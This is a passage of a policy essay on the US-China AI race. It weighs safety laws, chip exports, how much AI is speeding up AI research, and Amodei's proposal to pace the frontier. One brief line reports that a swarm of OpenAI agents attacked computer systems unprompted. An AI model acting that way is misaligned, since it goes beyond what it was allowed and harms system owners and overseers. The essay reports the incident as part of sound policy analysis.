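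Aschenbrenner and Amodei's answer is to offer the losers a deal. In Aschenbrenner's version, China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This would work only if China believed it had already lost. Until then, he acknowledges, both sides would have a strong incentive to strike first. Mateusz thinks that if the winner's advantage were large but not decisive, the two countries could end up in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

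Doing nothing may also be a better plan than Gwern suggests. He has in mind a year of growth at 10 percent or more, which wouldn't decide much, but an economy that doubled every month, as in Forethought's more extreme scenario, would be about 4,000 times larger by the end of the year.

### Would it matter who won?

Alexander argues that an aligned singularity would create so much abundance that it would hardly matter who won, and he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be tolerable rulers. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody can revolt against someone who controls a singularity. The ruler could also ask a computer the size of Jupiter for advice. Alexander's only conditions are that the ruler isn't a sadist and is decent enough to take that advice, though he admits that the condition about sadism is "doing a lot of work".

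One objection is that fear isn't the only reason rulers oppress people. Many have done it out of religious or political conviction, and a ruler who wants everyone to hold the correct beliefs may still want that when he is rich and safe. Also, for a period before the abundance arrived, a government would have powerful new surveillance tools and still fear revolt.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner adds that superintelligence could remove the usual ways in which dictatorships end. A ruler with a robot army would have no soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a world that can still notice and correct its mistakes. His worry isn't simply that Western values are better.

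Alexander said in 2025 that superintelligence should not fall to dictators, which means that the harm $C$ from losing the race is well above zero. This is consistent with his earlier comparison, since he can still think extinction is much worse than a Chinese victory.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Alexander has also changed his view of how likely self-improvement is. In 2023 he was "pretty skeptical" about it. In April 2025 he, Kokotajlo and three others published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The agents go from superhuman programming to superintelligence in less than a year, with a Chinese competitor not far behind. Alexander mainly turned the group's forecasts into a readable story, so he may not have agreed with every date. The takeoff in the story is much slower than an overnight one, and people have time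 to decide whether to slow down when they find signs of misalignment.

Some measurements can now be compared with the story. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75 percent failure rate at complex coding for inference (running finished models). OpenAI described humans as "still central to AI development". Some researchers were spending \$23,000 a day on their agents, so Alexander was right that compute would remain a constraint.

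If agents did a fraction $f$ of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. At OpenAI's figure of 46 percent, it would be less than twice as fast, far short of the speeds in Kokotajlo's argument. That figure only covers tasks of a certain length that people chose to hand over, so it can't be read as a share of all research. Steady automation could still feel sudden, because a tenfold speed-up needs 90 percent and a hundredfold speed-up needs only 9 percentage points more.

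The other new evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until early 2026 the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At that rate, OpenAI makes a year's worth of the old progress in about seven weeks.

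AI that had begun to improve itself might produce this bend in the line, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research all at once, with a lot of spare compute. A single bend fits either explanation. The next year or so of data should help to distinguish them, because the gains from a backlog would run out, while a feedback loop should make the line even steeper.

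Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Two broader indices of capability also don't show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

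There is good evidence that AI now does a substantial amount of AI research, and that one important measure of progress has sped up. Nobody has yet shown that the first caused the second, and neither finding shows a point at which a small lead suddenly becomes permanent. Companies are already acting without such proof. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

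## Would caution hand China the lead?

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race don't base their case on superintelligence. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, for example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed fears that AI would kill everyone, cause mass unemployment, increase inequality or damage society. He then wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

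Earlier in the essay, Andreessen argues that companies make the most money by selling a technology to everyone, as they did with electricity, cars and computers. Alexander uses the same three examples, and they suggest that nobody could keep AI to themselves for long. But Andreessen worries mainly about which kind of AI spreads. He believes that China's government wants to use AI to control its population and will export it along with 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. In response, he wants Americans to use AI throughout their economy as fast as they can.

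David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five big American companies were competing and that no single model dominated. A month later, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan defined winning as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share".

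A contest for market share has no end point. A leading supplier can be hard to displace once customers have built their systems around its chips, but American car makers once led the world market and lost that lead. Safety rules threaten America's share only if they make its products worse, more expensive or later than Chinese ones.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, takes a position between these advocates and Alexander. In his *2025 letter*, Wang doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because Chinese labs are close enough to follow, and the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. "There is no race with a clear end point," he writes, but a country can still do better or worse. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies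 to use AI. China's electricity generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024. If Wang is right, delaying a model's training by a few months matters much less than barely adding to the power supply for two decades.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen replies that the example of the atomic bomb supports Wang's argument only if the two countries are in something like the Cold War. In the Second World War, it would have mattered a great deal if Germany or Japan had built one first.

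### What safety rules would cost

In his November 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, and estimates what safety rules would cost. He divides the competition into compute, models and applications. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. Model quality depends mostly on compute, because each country soon learns or steals the other's better methods. China is most likely to win in applications, since it is already better at advanced manufacturing and its government can override worries about jobs or intellectual property.

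Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it tries to keep its models within a year or two of America's, partly through smuggled chips and stolen methods, while putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. Kyle Chan gave a similar account in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026. He wrote that some Chinese companies talk about AI with general human abilities, but that policymakers and most of the industry concentrate on efficiency, adoption and machines in the physical world, partly because chips and capital are scarce. If Ding is right that adoption decides which countries rise, the plan makes sense even for a country that stays behind in models.

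The safety laws Alexander discusses are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. They would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models can help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and report the results. He estimates that such testing would cost about \$25 million, while training a model like GPT-6 might cost \$25 billion or more. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. With 2 percent added to its costs, a country that could have trained a model 10 times larger than its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times larger.

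Alexander's own rule of thumb makes it possible to convert this into time. If each tenfold advantage in compute is worth $T$ years, an advantage of $A$ times is worth a lead of

$$L = T \log_{10} A \text{ years.}$$

With $T$ between one and two years, a 2 percent rise in costs shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, and that there are ten such burdens. A single 10 percent burden would shorten the lead by two weeks to a month, and ten of them would shorten it by five to ten months.

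This is a convincing answer to the claim that SB 53 will make the United States lose the race. It doesn't cover the ten or twenty years of going slowly that Alexander wanted in 2023. He says only that most people who want a pause want China to join it. In a footnote he predicts that China will compete seriously on compute from about 2035 and will then probably have more of it than the United States. A long American delay would therefore use up the years in which the United States has the advantage.

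Alexander thinks other kinds of AI regulation are more dangerous than safety laws. Colorado's AI Act makes schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions assess it every year for discrimination, and lets people appeal those decisions. Such a law burdens thousands of small users of AI applications, the area where China is strongest, while safety laws affect a few rich companies that build models.

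### The comparison with chip exports

Alexander compares his 1 or 2 percent with the effect of selling chips to China. His figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The paper examines Nvidia's planned B30A, which would have half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at about half the price, so a Chinese lab could buy twice as many. The institute estimates that an equally powerful training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20 percent more.

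The table gives its estimates of how much more compute the United States would add than China in 2026, assuming chip factories can't expand to meet Chinese orders. The last column, which applies Alexander's rule of thumb, is only a rough guide because the estimates leave out the chips each country already has.

| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in new compute | Lead at Alexander's rate |
|---|---|---|
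| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times | 18 to 36 months |
| No legal exports, but China smuggles 4 percent of American chips | 11.2 times | 13 to 25 months |
| Nvidia earns 26 percent of its revenue in China | 3.3 times | 6 to 12 months |
| Nvidia earns 45 percent of its revenue in China | 1.7 times | 3 to 6 months |
| All American chip companies earn 45 percent of their revenue in China | China ahead by 1.1 times | China ahead by two weeks to a month |

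A 2 percent safety burden would shorten any of these leads by three to six days, so Alexander's comparison holds even if his numbers are far off. His figure for America's existing advantage in AI supercomputers may well be wrong. The institute put that advantage at fivefold, half his figure. At his rate, a fivefold advantage is a lead of 8 to 17 months.

Alexander then accuses some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, of supporting chip exports. He suspects that they care less about China than they say and are using it to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign by technology companies to promote the same argument through newspaper advertisements and industry white papers.

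Sacks's position makes more sense if winning means market share, because Nvidia's sales in China then count towards an American victory. Supporters of exports also argue that these sales take customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, and so slow China's own industry. Alexander replies that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and then made its own. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would lose few sales to Nvidia. Someone who still prefers market share to a lead in models can consistently support exports, but can't also object that safety rules would shorten America's lead in models by a few days.

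The United States has since relaxed its controls somewhat. In December 2025 the Commerce Department moved to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* warns that labs have kept training their best models on older chips for about four years. A later Institute for Progress report explains that officials must now refuse a licence if a Chinese order would take chips from American customers. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith said Nvidia's best chips were still five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's.

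### Friction, ratchets and Chinese beliefs

The blogger Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. His main objection is that money is a poor measure of the burden that rules impose. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it slows the company by far more than that. He argues that safety evaluators would likewise slow everyone who has to wait for them, and that compliance work might put off the brilliant 22-year-olds the labs want to hire. One reader doubted this last point because the strong researchers he knew wanted AI developed with care, and many had moved to Anthropic.

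Alexander's estimate already includes some friction, which is why he uses 1 percent of training costs when testing costs a tenth of that. Neither he nor Krishnan has measured the friction, and Krishnan doesn't say how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. But working more slowly differs from paying more for each model, because the delay accumulates. If rules slow American research by a fraction $\phi$ while Chinese research carries on as before, the United States loses $\phi$ years of its lead every year, and a lead of $L$ years is gone after $L/\phi$ years. At 10 percent, a one-year lead would last a decade, but a three-month lead would last two and a half years. So Krishnan's objection is much stronger if the lead is short.

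Krishnan also argues that regulations tighten and rarely loosen. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of September 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration. Alexander concedes that activists begin with small demands and move on to larger ones. However, the rules on banks and airlines followed disasters, which fits Alexander's argument that modest rules now could prevent a catastrophe and the overreaction to it.

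That argument is one of four reasons Alexander gives for thinking that safety rules might even help America. The others are that better security keeps Chinese spies out as well as keeping AI in, that tracking devices on chips would make smuggling harder, and that American caution would strengthen advocates of caution in China. Krishnan answers that the labs already guard their models, and that theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress. Chip tracking is the most promising of the four, because the Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling cuts the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to about 11. But the laws Alexander was defending didn't include chip tracking, which was a demand for later.

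Alexander is confident largely because he thinks Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence. If they did, he says, they wouldn't be so relaxed about falling a year or two behind. Krishnan calls their view "an unstable parameter". Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, already believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party can redirect enormous amounts of money once it sees an opportunity. If China's leaders changed their minds, they might race harder, but they might also take the dangers more seriously and be more willing to negotiate.

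Krishnan finally lists five things that nobody knows:

- how fast AI will take off
- how hard alignment is
- how many companies will have the best models
- how much rules slow them
- how soon China will catch up

With four possible settings for each of the five, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible worlds, and he thinks Alexander is right in only some of them. He says that losing the race in a world of ordinary AI means "we're Europe", which he considers tolerable, but that losing is permanent in a world where "AI is god". He gives little weight to AI improving itself without human involvement, so by his own account the worst outcome of losing is unlikely. He ends by asking people to judge each rule separately and to say which future it is for. Alexander's calculation meets this standard fairly well for SB 53, but it is no reason to trust the next law.

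### A lead of about three months

The American lead in published models is now much shorter than one to two years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its model in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

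Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on how long a task each can complete. This estimate covers all open models, including American ones. Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models were catching up.

By Alexander's rule of thumb, a country with 1.3 to 1.8 times its rival's compute would have a lead of 93 days. If the United States has five or ten times as much compute as China, either compute adds less to a lead than he thought or the published models don't reflect the full lead.

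Both may be true. Raschka compares release dates, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for four months before releasing it, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready. The true gap would have been about six months instead of two. If Moonshot had also waited four months, the gap would still have been two months. The Institute for Progress thinks that the leading labs use most of their development compute for internal research, which outsiders can't see. A Chinese lab might also have a closed model better than any it has released. And if American companies hold models back for safety, the public gap will shrink even though their lead hasn't changed.

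### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants to slow AI development while staying ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of development in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with China.

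In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again rejected a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances wouldn't matter as much.

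Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

A 90-day wait is almost exactly as long as the public gap of 93 days, but it wouldn't use up all of it. Researchers could carry on with the older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research $k$ times faster than the old one, a wait of $W$ days sets the lab back by

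$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) \text{ days.}$$

If the new model doubled the pace, for example, each wait would take 30 to 45 days off the public lead. Two waits would use up most of that lead, and three would probably use up all of it, unless Chinese labs slowed down too. This helps explain why Amodei wants to keep the export controls. The more they slow Chinese labs, the more times the United States can wait and still stay ahead.

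Some critics think the waits are much too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Eli Lifland, one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

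In his 2025 essay, Alexander pointed out a difficulty with such a deal. The United States is mostly building AI, while China is still mostly developing chips. If both stopped building AI, China could keep improving its chips and would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He thought a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, compensate the United States in some other way, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up.
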